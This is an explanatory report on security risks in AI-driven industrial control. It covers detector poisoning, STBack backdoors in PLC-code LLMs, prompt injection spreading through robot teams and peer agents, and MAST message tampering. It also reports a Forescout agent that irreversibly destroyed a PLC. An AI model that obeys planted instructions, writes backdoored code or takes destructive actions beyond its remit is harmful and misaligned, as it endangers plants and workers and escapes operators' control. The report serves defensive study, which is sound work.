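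In one attack, a flow sensor between two vessels reported too high a flow for nearly three hours. The controller closed a valve, and liquid built up in the first vessel. When the false readings stopped, the true flow was much too low, so the controller opened the valve. The liquid rushed into the second vessel, overfilled it and triggered the shutdown. An engineer looking for the cause would probably have started with the second vessel, whose sensors had worked correctly throughout.

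The four attacks raised between 73 and 349 alerts on the original detector. After retraining on 4 to 11 poisoned samples, the detector raised no alerts for three of them. It raised 71 for the fourth, but only just before the shutdown, too late to help. The attacker compromised the integrity of the readings, then of the detector's learned model of normal behavior, and finally the plant's availability. The safety limits worked as designed, but the attacker's goal was to make them shut down the plant.

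Kravchik and Shabtai distinguish this kind of poisoning from one that makes a detector raise many false alarms. That second kind would attack the detector's availability directly, and operators would presumably switch the detector off.

The simulation also showed how hard the attack is. The back-gradient method was too erratic to use here. The plant's controllers reacted to each poisoned reading and changed other signals that the detector was checking. The attack therefore required training one model to predict these reactions and another to predict whether a given reading would shut the plant down too early. For one attack, the data for the shutdown model came from 19,537 simulated trials. An attacker could not run thousands of trials on a working plant and would need an accurate simulator of it. That need is probably the strongest practical protection most plants have.

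But an attacker may not need to know every detail of the detector. On artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues calculated poison for a detector trained with one algorithm and tried it on detectors trained with two other algorithms. They report that 40% and 28% of successful poisonings carried over, based on 32 successes in 60 combinations. But their table lists only 30 combinations and 16 successes, of which 13 (81%) and 9 (56%) carried over. The poison failed in all 70 tests against a different type of network, though it did reduce that network's error on the planned attack.

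### Attack readings in the training archive

Many plants train their detectors offline, on data exported from the historian, so an attacker may be able to poison a detector by altering the archived data. Poisoning can also happen by accident, if somebody exports a week of data without noting that an attack took place during it. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 11 detectors cope with poisoned training data, again using data from SWaT.

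They contaminated the normal training data in three ways: adding attack readings at random, adding the attack readings closest to the average normal reading, and adding noise to some of the normal readings. The added or altered readings amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the original training data. They ran each of the 12 combinations three times and set each detector's threshold on clean, labelled data. The table shows each detector's performance with clean training data and its largest loss in any combination.

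| Detector | What makes a reading suspicious | F1, clean | Attacks missed, clean | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Poor reconstruction of a 30-reading sequence | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Sparser surroundings than its neighbours have | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Unusual angles to nearby training readings | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
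| Autoencoder | Poor reconstruction of a single reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position outside a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Departure from the main patterns of variation | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram score | Rare values on individual sensors | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
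| Cluster-based outlier factor | Distance from large clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating it with random splits | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a robust average | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Adding random attack readings did the most damage. At 1%, the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 score fell from 0.848 to 0.335 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to 0.440. One per cent of the full training pool is about 2,770 readings, or 46 minutes of data at SWaT's rate of one per second. In their worst conditions, the three detectors that compare a reading with its neighbours scored between 0.20 and 0.22. A detector that flagged every reading would have scored 0.217, because about 12% of the readings were attacks.

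The nearest-neighbour detector is fragile because it measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training reading, so five planted readings close to a planned attack are enough to make the attack look normal. PCA, by contrast, summarises the whole dataset, so a few thousand unusual readings among hundreds of thousands barely change it.

But the experiment probably exaggerates the difference. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the readings randomly between training and testing, which they list as a limitation. An attack reading in the test set could therefore be nearly identical to one planted in the training data and recorded a second earlier. In a real plant, readings left in the training data by last year's attack would resemble this year's attack less closely.

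The planted readings were not designed to defeat PCA, so its good result may not hold against a targeted attack. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work outside industry in which carefully chosen data did distort PCA detectors. The added noise had little effect on any detector, but it was small compared with each sensor's normal variation, so this result is weak evidence of how the detectors would handle deliberate falsification.

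The isolation forest's performance did not drop in any condition, but it missed 42% of attacks even with clean training data. The researchers favour PCA and the one-class SVM as compromises. Operators who are confident in their archive would do better with the LSTM autoencoder. Checking the archive's attack dates against the incident log takes little effort and can provide some of that confidence.

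### A controller designed from false data

Engineers can also use plant data to design the controller. They vary the plant's inputs, record how it responds, and calculate a rule for setting the inputs from the readings. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who falsifies the readings during this stage can make the finished controller unstable without changing the anomaly score.

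A one-sensor example shows how. Let x be the number of degrees by which an oven is above its target and u the change in its gas supply, and suppose the oven follows

next x = x + 0.5u

The designer would learn this equation from unaltered data and might choose u = −x. The next x is then 0.5x, so any error halves at each step. Suppose the attacker reverses the sign of every recorded x. The altered data fit the equation next x = x − 0.5u just as well as the unaltered data fit the true one. The designer concludes that more gas cools the oven and chooses u = x. On the real oven, the next x is then 1.5x, so every error grows by half at each step.

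The anomaly score measures how far the data depart from the best-fitting of the models the designer considers possible. In the example, both sets of data fit a possible model perfectly, so both score zero. Tsuboi and colleagues worked out exactly which transformations of this general kind leave the score unchanged for any data. The attacker has to apply the same transformation throughout, and it has to preserve the size of the random errors relative to their normal spread. It also has to turn every model the designer considers possible into another such model. Within these limits, the attacker can search for the most harmful transformation and apply it to each reading as it arrives.

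They tested the attack on a simulated suspension system with four state variables and two inputs. They judged the finished controller by its spectral radius, the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks at each step. With unaltered data the radius was 0.924, so disturbances died away. With the poisoned data it was 2.674, and the anomaly score was 2.34 × 10⁻²³, which is zero apart from rounding. An older method that altered the data by a similar amount reached a radius of only 1.234 and raised the score to about 22,100.

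The attacker in this test knew the true plant, the design method and the detector, and altered all four readings. The data contained no noise and covered only 15 time steps. The attack also required large changes. When a penalty on large changes cut their size from 23.2 to 9.0, the spectral radius fell to 0.990, so the controller was stable.

The mathematics assumes that the designer has no prior knowledge of how the inputs affect the plant. Most engineers know something about this, such as that gas heats an oven, which is enough to rule out the reversed sign in the example. With four linked readings, a harmful transformation could be less obvious. The attack also ends before the controller goes into service, so a cautious first run with unaltered readings should reveal the instability. If operators skip that run, the breach of integrity in the design data could quickly cause a loss of availability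 and perhaps damage.

### A backdoor in a model that writes PLC code

Some manufacturers now use LLMs to write PLC programs, and Siemens sells a product for this. An attacker can poison such a model through the examples it learns from. An, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots* with STBack, a method that plants a backdoor. The model behaves normally until a request contains a particular trigger, and then it writes malicious code.

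Malicious PLC logic commonly lies dormant until a condition is met, then operates an actuator incorrectly, falsifies a reading or locks out the operator. The researchers first produced malicious programs using six patterns designed for PLCs, and refined them automatically to look harmless. They then fine-tuned (further trained) several LLMs on examples that each paired a request containing the trigger with a malicious program. The trigger was part of the request's ordinary meaning, so an engineer could type it without suspecting anything.

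The attack succeeded 82.92% of the time on average, and existing defences against backdoors did not stop it. The malicious programs were more than 95% similar in meaning to harmless ones and passed the researchers' quality checks. A program with a high similarity score can still be dangerous, since changing one comparison in a long program can leave a valve open.

Ordinary testing is likely to miss dormant code, because a test rarely creates the condition that triggers it. Formal verification is better suited, because it proves mathematically that no state the program can reach will break a stated rule, such as "never run a pump with its outlet shut". However, it can prove only the rules that somebody has written down, and it has to cover the whole program. Some verifiers for ladder diagrams leave out the code inside function blocks, which are reusable components where malicious logic is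 easy to hide. A verifier that includes those blocks could catch much of what testing misses, whether or not an LLM wrote the code.

The attack compromises the integrity of the model first, then that of the PLC program. If the attacker has published the model for others to download, the second compromise may happen months later and at a different company. An engineer who reviews the code can still stop the attack, but the refinements were meant to get past such a review.

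### What an agent remembers

An LLM agent usually learns by saving notes, without retraining. When a job resembles an earlier one, the agent adds the relevant notes to the model's prompt. A false note takes effect as soon as the agent retrieves it, and a single note may be enough. Poisoning a detector changes the network's weights and takes effect only when the plant retrains the detector. However, an engineer can read and delete a false note, while nobody can identify the poisoned part of an autoencoder.

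An attacker may also find it easier to plant text in an agent's notes than in a library of manuals. A person normally handles a manual before it enters the library, but an agent writes its own notes, often from text it has just read. An instruction hidden in a work order could therefore remain in the agent's notes after the work order is gone.

Deleting the false note may not be enough either. In the oven example, the agent stored the conclusion that the oven needs an extra ten degrees. If the agent then runs the oven hot for a month and saves a note about every batch, dozens of notes will support the error, and none will contain a reference to the falsified historian data. Recording the source of each note would help an engineer who finds a false reading to find every conclusion based on it.

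In the ConfGuard tests, an attacker who first corrupted the monitor's stored history of accepted predictions could cause far more false alarms, even though the predictor and the monitor's rules stayed the same. This suggests how much a corrupted store can matter, although the store in these tests held predictions and not an LLM's notes.

### The cost of not learning

The simplest way to prevent this kind of poisoning is to freeze the model, but a frozen model goes out of date, and may do so quickly. Kravchik and colleagues cite a test on two datasets collected from the same testbed at different times. The process had changed so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data until the researchers retrained it. A similar shift caused the flood of false alarms from Shi and colleagues' detector. Operators would soon ignore or switch off such a detector, and the plant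 would lose its protection even without an attack.

The self-adjusting threshold that largely fixed that detector is itself a small learning model, and an attacker could try to raise it gradually, as with the baseline in the oven example. The plant can't avoid the choice by moving the learning to another part of the system.

Most plants are more certain to face drift than poisoning. Machines always age, while a successful poisoning attack needs control of a sensor or an archive, considerable knowledge and, in a running plant, probably a simulator. Retraining therefore still makes sense, but in batches that an engineer approves rather than continuously. Waiting a few weeks before adding new data to the training set would also help, because an intruder discovered in that time will not yet have affected the model.

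The plant can also run the previous model beside the new one and investigate where their outputs differ. This catches sudden changes better than slow ones, since an attacker who shifts the model slightly with each retraining may never cause much difference between consecutive versions. Comparing the new model with one from a year earlier would reveal more, but ordinary wear would also cause more false alarms.

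A more direct test is to replay recorded or simulated attacks through each retrained detector before it goes into service. The kind of poisoning that Kravchik and colleagues studied reduces the detector's error on one planned attack. If the replayed attacks include a similar one, the detector's error on it will fall noticeably from one version to the next, even while the error is still high enough to raise an alarm.

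## Tampered messages between agents and robots

Even when a plant controls what its models learn, attackers may tamper with the messages its agents exchange. Suppose the curing oven's agent relies on an agent on the loading line to report incoming work, such as whether the next brackets are thick. An attacker who wants to overheat the oven could alter that report on the network or manipulate the loading agent into sending a false one. If a single LLM directs both machines, text aimed at one may affect the other without any message passing between them.

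Researchers have rarely tested message tampering on machines. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 58 attacks on robots and similar systems that run on large AI models, along with 61 defences. Only four of the attacks and four of the defences involved communication between robots.

### One model directing several robots

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) attacked a team of two or three simulated kitchen robots. The robots had 30 steps to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg.

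One controller, LLaMAR, ran the whole team using GPT-4o mini, the same small model as in the simulated factory. A planner split the task into subtasks, an actor chose each robot's next action, and a verifier judged which subtasks were finished. The actor handled all the robots in a single call, with a prompt that listed what Alice could see and then what Bob could see. The model replied with an action for each. A separate program without an LLM read the results directly from the simulator, so the attack could not distort the scores.

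The planted text imitated a notice saying that the mug and egg were contaminated. A real robot might read such a notice on a wall, but LLaMAR can't read signs, so the researchers added the text to a robot's list of observations. They point out that this makes their success rates an upper limit.

They first tried five kinds of text on a single robot. With two of them, a fake system override and a false report that the fridge was leaking, the robot put nothing in the fridge in any of ten runs each. The robot almost never did what the leak report suggested instead, so the attacker's own goal failed, but the breach of integrity still caused a loss of availability.

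The robot could still do some of its work under the contaminated-items notice, so the researchers used that notice to study how an attack spreads through a team.

| Robots | Whose observations contained the text | Other robots that acted on it | Team finished its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nobody's | n/a | 2 of 5 runs |
| 2 | Alice's | Bob, in 5 of 5 runs | 3 of 5 runs |
| 2 | Bob's | None | 0 of 5 runs |
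| 3 | Nobody's | n/a | 2 of 5 runs |
| 3 | Alice's | Bob and Charlie, each in 3 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| 3 | Charlie's | None | 4 of 5 runs |

The two-robot team broke 80% of the target objects on average, whichever robot's observations contained the text. In 13 of the 30 attacked team runs, the robots achieved the attacker's goal and also finished the food task, so a supervisor who checked only the finished work would not have noticed the attack.

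Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that the attack spreads only forwards through the prompt, because the model has already chosen Alice's action by the time it reads text in Bob's part. A single call can't work that way, because the model receives the entire prompt before it writes the first action. Their counts suggest a simpler explanation. When both robots had the text in view, Bob averaged 7.2 attempts to break things and Alice averaged 2.4, so the model seems to have assigned most of the extra work to Bob regardless of where the text appeared. If so, their advice to list the least trusted robot last might fail in a team that divides its work differently.

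The main defence was to give each robot its own call to the actor, containing only that robot's observations. With the text in Alice's view, Bob then broke nothing in five runs. When the robots shared a call, Bob had broken something in all five runs of one test but only three of five in a repeat, so results from five runs are unstable. Still, if separate calls made no difference, a split as lopsided as the combined eight of ten against none of five would occur less than one time in a hundred. Alice kept obeying the text, so the team still broke half the targets.

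Separate calls did not fully isolate the robots, which still shared a planner and a memory. In three of the five runs, the planner added orders, such as breaking the mug, to the subtasks in Bob's prompt. The model did not follow these orders, apparently because they conflicted with the assigned task. Eleven reworded attacks, tried once each, also failed to make Bob break anything.

The twelfth claimed that the egg was contaminating the food Bob was handling, which made breaking it seem like part of his task. This claim entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in the stated reasons for Bob's actions in four. But Bob broke the egg in only one run, after the food was in the fridge. A false reason that fits an agent's task evidently works better for an attacker than a competing order.

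The experiment differs from factory work in several ways. The robots often failed even without an attack, which would be unacceptable in production. The simulator does not model injury or fire, and it lets a robot slice an egg that is already broken. Factory robots usually repeat a narrow range of movements, and their controllers can block forbidden ones. The kitchen robots also never sent each other messages. The attack spread because one model processed all the robots' observations, so the closest industrial equivalent is a supervising agent that schedules a whole production cell.

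### Robots that pass an attack on

Robots with separate models can spread an attack through their ordinary messages to each other. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each robot in a simulated team its own LLM and let the attacker talk to only one of them. In their attack, InfectBot, the attacker persuades that robot to adopt a fictitious team protocol, which the robot then passes on in its coordination messages. Once the protocol has spread, the attacker triggers unsafe actions, such as leaving an assigned patrol zone in a warehouse or using a camera in a private part of a hospital.

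Of 832 unsafe events, 512 (61.5%) followed a message that another robot had forwarded, and 86 occurred after at least five relays. Integrity failed first each time, and in the hospital confidentiality failed next because the robots were filming where they should not have been.

Testing each robot alone would have missed the problem. GPT-5.1 got a perfect score for resisting harmful requests made directly to a robot, but the attack in the warehouse took an average of 4.4 rounds with GPT-5.1 and 11.5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that coordinates well may also coordinate faster around a false instruction.

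The damage depends partly on which agents and robots may communicate with each other. In a follow-up, *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated six ground robots and three drones patrolling a warehouse under two arrangements. In one, a central planner proposed a plan and the robots settled the details among themselves. In the other, the robots reported only to the planner, which revised the plan and assigned the tasks. The attacker either talked to one robot from outside or controlled one from within. The table shows the average number of unsafe actions, out of nine possible for the outside attacker and eight for the inside one, when the robots' prompts included safety rules.

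| Model | Outside attacker, robots talk | Outside attacker, planner decides | Inside attacker, robots talk | Inside attacker, planner decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.8 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.8 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.8 |

Keeping the planner in charge greatly reduced what an outsider could do, but it helped less consistently against an insider. Without the safety rules, the insider caused six of the eight unsafe actions with every model, even though the planner was in charge. The researchers assumed that the attacker could not compromise the planner, which would be the obvious target in such a system.

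Huang and colleagues found the most damage in teams with no planner. But they tested those teams on different tasks, so the tasks may partly explain the ranking.

### Requests from a peer

An attack may also spread because a model is more likely to follow a harmful request from another agent than from a person. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to make 18 models install malware on a test computer. The request came from the user, from hidden text in a document, or from a second agent that had read such a document. Seventeen models (94.4%) followed the user's request, 15 (83.3%) followed the hidden text, and all 18 followed the other agent's request.

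These figures overstate the difference. A model counted as vulnerable if any one of up to 18 trials succeeded. Only Llama 4 never obeyed the user, and only Llama 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never obeyed the document. The finding that models obey a peer after refusing someone else therefore comes from only three models. The agent that received the peer's request also had no job except to carry out such requests, so its obedience is not very surprising.

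The experiment is more useful as a test of tools. The researchers gave three of the models a tool that could only check a network connection. When the request came from a peer agent, the receiving agent extracted the network address and dropped the malicious part. The same tool did not stop the attack when the request came from the user or a document. With a file-search tool that could also start other programs, all three models obeyed the peer again.

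For the oven, this favours a tool that can only set a temperature. Another agent could still request a wrong temperature, but it could not use the oven's agent to take over the computer.

The models in this test date from July 2025 or earlier, and developers have since made models considerably more resistant to planted text. The later result with GPT-5.1 suggests that resisting such text better when it comes from users and documents does not guarantee resisting it better from peer agents.

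### Messages altered in transit

An attacker on the network can change the messages agents send without tampering with the agents themselves. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a system that does this over several rounds of conversation. MAST spreads its effect over a series of small changes because a single small change rarely affects the result and a large one is easy to spot.

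A small Llama model plans the attack. In each round, it selects which agent to mislead and how, or leaves the messages unchanged. To train it, the researchers searched through many possible sequences of changes, estimated the damage from each, and trained the model on pairs of options to prefer the more damaging one. Every altered message had to stay close to the original in meaning and wording, as measured by two similarity scores.

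The targets were groups of agents running Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote code, did research tasks and answered exam questions, and they communicated in an open discussion, a chain or a hierarchy. MAST succeeded in 71.8% to 95.3% of cases, depending on the task and the type of group. Another program running the same model checked the messages for tampering and missed MAST 67.5% to 82.6% of the time. An earlier attack that intercepted messages and openly tried to persuade the recipient went undetected less than half the time.

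Most of MAST's success came from the training. Without it, the success rate on the coding and research tasks fell from 90.2% to 31.9%. Dropping the requirement to preserve meaning hardly changed the success rate on those tasks, but reduced the share that escaped detection from 78.6% to 53.6%.

MAST set its own goal for each task, and an attack succeeded if that goal appeared in the group's final output. The success rates therefore don't measure how often an attacker with a particular aim, such as overheating one oven, would succeed. Factory messages are also often short and numerical, which leaves less room for subtle rewording. The attacker may not need it, though, since a target of 200 °C looks as ordinary as one of 190 °C.

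The MAST attack first breaches confidentiality, because it has to read the messages before it can alter them convincingly. It then breaches integrity by forwarding the altered version. In a plant, it could also reduce availability if the recipient stopped a healthy machine or damaged one.

### OPC UA and MQTT

Whether an attacker could do this in a plant depends on the communication channel. Two common ones are OPC UA and MQTT. OPC UA (Open Platform Communications Unified Architecture) lets equipment from different manufacturers exchange data. Each server presents a device as a set of named items, such as sensor values and functions. A client with permission can read or write values and call functions. The protocol can authenticate the client, sign messages so that the recipient can detect changes, and encrypt them, but the plant's owner can switch these protections off.

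Many owners seem to leave OPC UA's protections off. In a scan that ran from June 2024 to June 2025, Bitsight's *OPC UA Exposure Snapshot* counted 14,220 OPC UA devices reachable over the internet, in 99 countries. FlowFuse's *OPC UA Protocol Security* (2026), an article by a software vendor, adds from Bitsight's findings that 51.74% of these devices, or roughly 7,400, allowed access without authentication. Among those that reported their security modes, 80.26% supported one with no encryption. Most servers open to anonymous users also had auditing disabled, so an intruder would leave little trace. FlowFuse blames the owners' configuration choices and not the protocol, which is fair, although a protection that so many owners leave off may also be too hard to set up.

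The percentages need careful interpretation because anonymous access may let a stranger read data without being able to change it, and a server that supports an unencrypted mode may not use it for every connection. Devices on the open internet are also a poor sample of those inside plants. Their owners may be unusually careless, but an owner who trusts the plant's outer firewall might leave the same settings on hundreds of internal devices that internet scans can't reach.

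The trend is also unclear. APNIC's *How secure is your industrial network?* (2020) counted 1,114 OPC UA servers in a single scan in August 2020, excluding servers that only announce where others are. Bitsight counted every device it saw during a year, so the two totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports that the number of exposed industrial systems of all kinds stayed flat in 2025.

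MQTT sends messages through a central program called a broker. A sensor publishes its reading under a topic, such as "oven/temperature", and the broker forwards it to every program that has subscribed to that topic. Authentication and encryption are optional here too. A standard MQTT message doesn't identify its publisher, so subscribers rely on the broker to control which devices may publish on each topic. If the broker lets any connected device publish on the loading line's topic, an attacker could use a hacked camera to send the oven's agent a false message that thick brackets are coming. An attacker could also flood the broker with traffic, cutting off all publishers and subscribers at once.

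Encrypting the connections to the broker stops outsiders from reading or changing messages in transit. It does not help if the attacker controls the broker, which has to decrypt each message before forwarding it. If the sender includes a signature in the message, the receiver can still detect tampering, because any change the broker makes to the content invalidates the signature.

### A true signature on a false message

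Signatures would stop MAST almost entirely. The sender calculates a signature from the exact text and a secret key, and the recipient rejects the message if a single character has changed. Preserving the message's meaning would not help attackers unless they had stolen the key.

A signature proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. InfectBot would work just as well if messages were signed, because every false instruction comes from a genuine member of the team. Signatures also wouldn't stop a loading agent from reporting thick brackets after somebody has planted a false shift note.

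The recipient therefore also needs a way to check the claim. Huang and colleagues built a gate that records each claim's source and looks for supporting evidence before another robot can reuse the claim. The gate reduced the violation rate from 70.0% to 36.6%.

In another task, robots had to match items to suitable carriers and support each report or handoff with what they found on inspection. With the planner in charge, messages from a compromised robot led to an unsafe action or a relay in about 39% to 45% of cases, compared with 88% to 98% in the patrol task. This gap suggests that requiring evidence helps, though other differences between the tasks may explain part of it.

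Some claims are easier to check than others. A scale under the conveyor can test whether the brackets are thick, but no sensor can confirm another agent's statement that it is about to stop for maintenance. The recipient would have to consult the maintenance schedule or ask a person.

### Agreement with a liar in the group

When no direct check is available, several agents can compare what they have heard. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem. Without signatures, a group of n agents can reach agreement despite f liars only if

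n ≥ 3f + 1

To survive one liar, the group therefore needs four agents.

Three agents are too few to identify which one is sending false reports. Suppose agent A reports to B and C whether a tank is full. B receives "full" from A, but C tells B that A reported "empty". B can't tell whether A sent two different reports or C misreported what A sent.

When agent D joins, A reports to the other three, and each of them tells the other two what it heard. If only C lies, B has "full" from A and D and "empty" from C, so the majority matches A's true report. If A is the liar and says "full" to B and C but "empty" to D, then B, C and D each end up with two reports of "full" and one of "empty", so they all reach the same decision.

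In the second case the tank may actually be empty. The method guarantees only that the honest agents reach the same decision and that they accept an honest sender's report. That is valuable when two robots must not enter the same space, but an honest agent with a falsified sensor can still lead the whole group to agree on a false level.

Signing messages reduces the number of agents required, because C can no longer misreport what A said without being detected. Three agents can then reach agreement even if one of them lies, as long as messages arrive on time.

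The guarantee also fails if more than f agents send false messages, and one planted text could make several agents do so at once. Suppose a text fools each of four agents 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, it fools two or more of them about 0.06% of the time. If all four run on the same model and read the same text, it may fool either all of them or none. The group would then fail 1% of the time, as often as a single agent.

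Buying models from different companies may not solve this. In the malware experiment, one of the six prompts worked on all 18 models when the request came from a peer. Liu and colleagues recommend designing robot teams on the assumption that some members are compromised. They also warn that an LLM used as a checker may share the weaknesses of the model it checks or rely on the same false data.

The four parties should therefore differ in what they measure and how they decide, as well as who made them. For the oven, the loading agent's report could be one vote, and a scale, a camera and the order database could supply the other three. Ordinary code can count the votes, since text in a shift note cannot change how it counts. If the scale and the camera both indicate thin brackets, the oven can stay at 180 °C while a technician measures one.

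## Agents that can be made to stop production

An attacker who wants to overheat the oven with a false report of thick brackets has to get that report past the scale and the camera. Halting the line may take less care, particularly if the plant lets an agent stop machines by itself. Le and Stadler (2026) trained such an agent at KTH Royal Institute of Technology and describe it in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*. The agent, which contains no LLM, watches a plant's network for intruders and can reboot an industrial process to remove one.

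### Six packet counts and seven choices

The plant was a software replica in which each device ran as a separate container. Two PLCs controlled two water tanks. Two operator screens and an engineering workstation supervised the PLCs and could be reached from an office network. The attacker already controlled a computer on the office network. To tamper with the tanks, the attacker had to find one of the three supervisory computers, scan it, break in and study how it controlled the PLCs.

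The agent could not observe these steps directly. Every 30 seconds it received six counts of packets, the small units in which data cross a network. One count covered traffic between the network's segments, three covered traffic between the office network and each supervisory computer, and two covered traffic between the supervisory network and each PLC. The agent then chose one of seven actions: wait, reset one of the three supervisory computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target, renews its credentials and changes its network address, which locks the intruder out but can interrupt production.

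Le and Stadler treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making repeated decisions without seeing the true situation. The situation includes the attacker's progress on each computer, the condition of each tank and the attacker's latest action, which gives 7,500 combinations. The agent estimates how likely each combination is and tries to minimise the expected total cost over 100 periods, or 50 minutes. The researchers set the costs as follows.

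| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attacker has scanned a supervisory computer | 0.2 per period |
| Attacker has broken into it | 1.5 per period |
| Attacker has learned to control the PLCs from it | 3.5 per period |
| Attacker has corrupted a tank process | 10 per period |
| Agent resets one supervisory computer | 2 |
| Agent resets one tank process | 3 |
| Agent resets everything | 12 |

### Fourteen days of traffic

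The researchers ran the replica for 40,000 periods, about 14 days, and recorded the packet counts during different attacker actions. Measuring the counts for every combination of situation and defensive action would have taken about 100 million periods, or roughly a century, so they assumed that the counts depended only on what the attacker was doing at the time. This leaves out the traffic that a reset creates, for example when the operators' screens have to learn a PLC's new address.

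The agent was then trained in a much faster simulator that drew its packet counts from these measurements. Each training run contained five million decisions, or nearly five years of plant time, but the agent settled on a strategy in about an hour on a laptop processor.

The best version kept 500 guesses about the true situation. In each period it updated every guess by simulating the next actions, then favoured the guesses that best fit the new packet counts. If the first tank was corrupted in 350 of the 500 guesses, the agent estimated a 70% probability that it was corrupted. It chose its action based on these probabilities.

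Le and Stadler tested the agent on the replica in 20 episodes against each of three attackers. One went straight for the tanks, one explored first, and one avoided whatever the agent had recently reset. The agent's total cost was close to that of an idealised agent that could see the true situation, and lower than that of versions that worked from the raw counts. In the simulator, it also beat a simple threshold rule.

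However, the agent needs a model of the attacker's behaviour to update its guesses. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the strongest version therefore relied on a description of the attacker it faced. A real intruder who behaves differently might be harder to follow, and Le and Stadler did not study how well the agent copes with other attacks or networks.

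### The price of a wrong reboot

The cost table makes the agent quick to reset the process. Let p be the probability that an attacker has corrupted a tank. Waiting one more period has an expected cost of 10p, and a reset costs 3, so over a single period a reset is worthwhile once p exceeds 30%. But the corruption lasts until someone resets the process. With ten periods left, leaving it alone has an expected cost of 100p, and the break-even point falls to 3%. An agent that reset at that point would be minimising its expected costs even though 97% of its resets would be unnecessary. This calculation somewhat overstates how readily the agent would reset, because a real strategy can wait a period for more evidence.

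A reset penalty of 3 may suit a small water tank. Rebooting the curing oven could ruin a batch, and some furnaces and chemical reactors take days to restart. If the penalty were 300, the agent in this calculation would never reboot with ten periods left, however high its estimated probability of an attack. The plant would have to set the penalty separately for each process, and perhaps for each stage of a batch. Nyberg and Johnson (2023), also at KTH, had already penalised a simulated defence agent for the downtime its own measures caused.

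Le and Stadler report the total cost of each episode but not how many of the reboots were unnecessary. Every test included an attacker, whereas a real plant will usually have none. A plant manager would want to know how often the agent reboots a process when there is no attack. Le and Stadler leave operational safety to future work, including a planned test on an industrial testbed, so nothing yet prevents the agent from rebooting a process at a dangerous moment.

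In these tests, the attacker first compromised integrity by taking over a computer or corrupting a tank. The agent then gave up some availability to restore integrity.

### Could an attacker provoke the reboots?

The attackers in Le and Stadler's study all aimed to corrupt the tanks. None tried to make the agent reset anything, though the design suggests that an attacker could.

The six counts don't show what is in the packets, so harmless traffic in the right quantity looks the same as a scan or a break-in. An attacker could probably send enough packets from one office computer to a supervisory computer to make the agent reset it, without breaking in. If each reset took a screen out of service for two minutes and the attacker provoked one every five minutes, the operators would be without that screen 40% of the time.

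Provoking a reset of a tank process looks harder because an office computer cannot directly change the traffic between a PLC and the supervisory network. It may still be possible, since the agent's estimate for the tanks also depends on its estimate of the intruder's progress elsewhere.

Availability would fail first in such an attack. The attacker would not have altered any data, model or command, and the packet counts would be accurate, but the agent would draw the wrong conclusion from genuine traffic.

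Capping the number of resets would limit the damage, but an attacker could use up the allowance with decoys before the real intrusion, much as forced escalations could use up the maintenance planners' time. A stronger defence is to require a different kind of evidence, such as a changed PLC program, before resetting a process. Pogorelec suggests showing operators the probability that an intruder has broken into each computer. Operators, who would know whether a tank was halfway through a batch, could then decide whether to reboot. This is slower, so a plant might let the agent reset supervisory computers on its own but have it ask a person before resetting a process.

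### A controller lost for good

A process normally recovers after a reboot, but in a 2026 experiment by the security company Forescout, an AI agent left a PLC permanently unusable. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, was helping the company's researchers with offensive security work on a test device, so no factory lost production. Nobody had intended to destroy the PLC, and Forescout reports that the agent was following its instructions when it did so.

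The agent's unwanted change was first a failure of integrity, and it then made the device permanently unavailable. The incident shows that a plant can lose equipment through an agent's access even when no attacker has compromised the agent. Forescout considers a wrong action by an authorised agent a more immediate risk than an agent that decides by itself to attack a controller. One lost device is not enough to estimate how often such losses would happen, and offensive research is riskier than most plant work.

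Forescout advises companies to decide in advance which defensive responses they will delegate to software, within what limits, and how to reverse them. Destroying a controller cannot be reversed, so the agent should not have access that would let it destroy one. The oven tool suggested earlier, which can only set a temperature, would prevent this. The plant also needs a spare PLC, a current copy of its program and someone who can install both.

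### How a small flood becomes a long delay

An attacker can also stop an agent from acting by overloading the server that runs its model. The flood in the simulated factory crashed the agents, but a much smaller flood can be enough, because delays grow steeply well before a server reaches its limit.

Suppose a server can handle an average of m requests a second and receives an average of l. It handles them one at a time, and both the arrivals and the handling times vary at random, in the way that the simplest queueing model assumes. The average delay from arrival to answer is then

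W = 1/(m − l)

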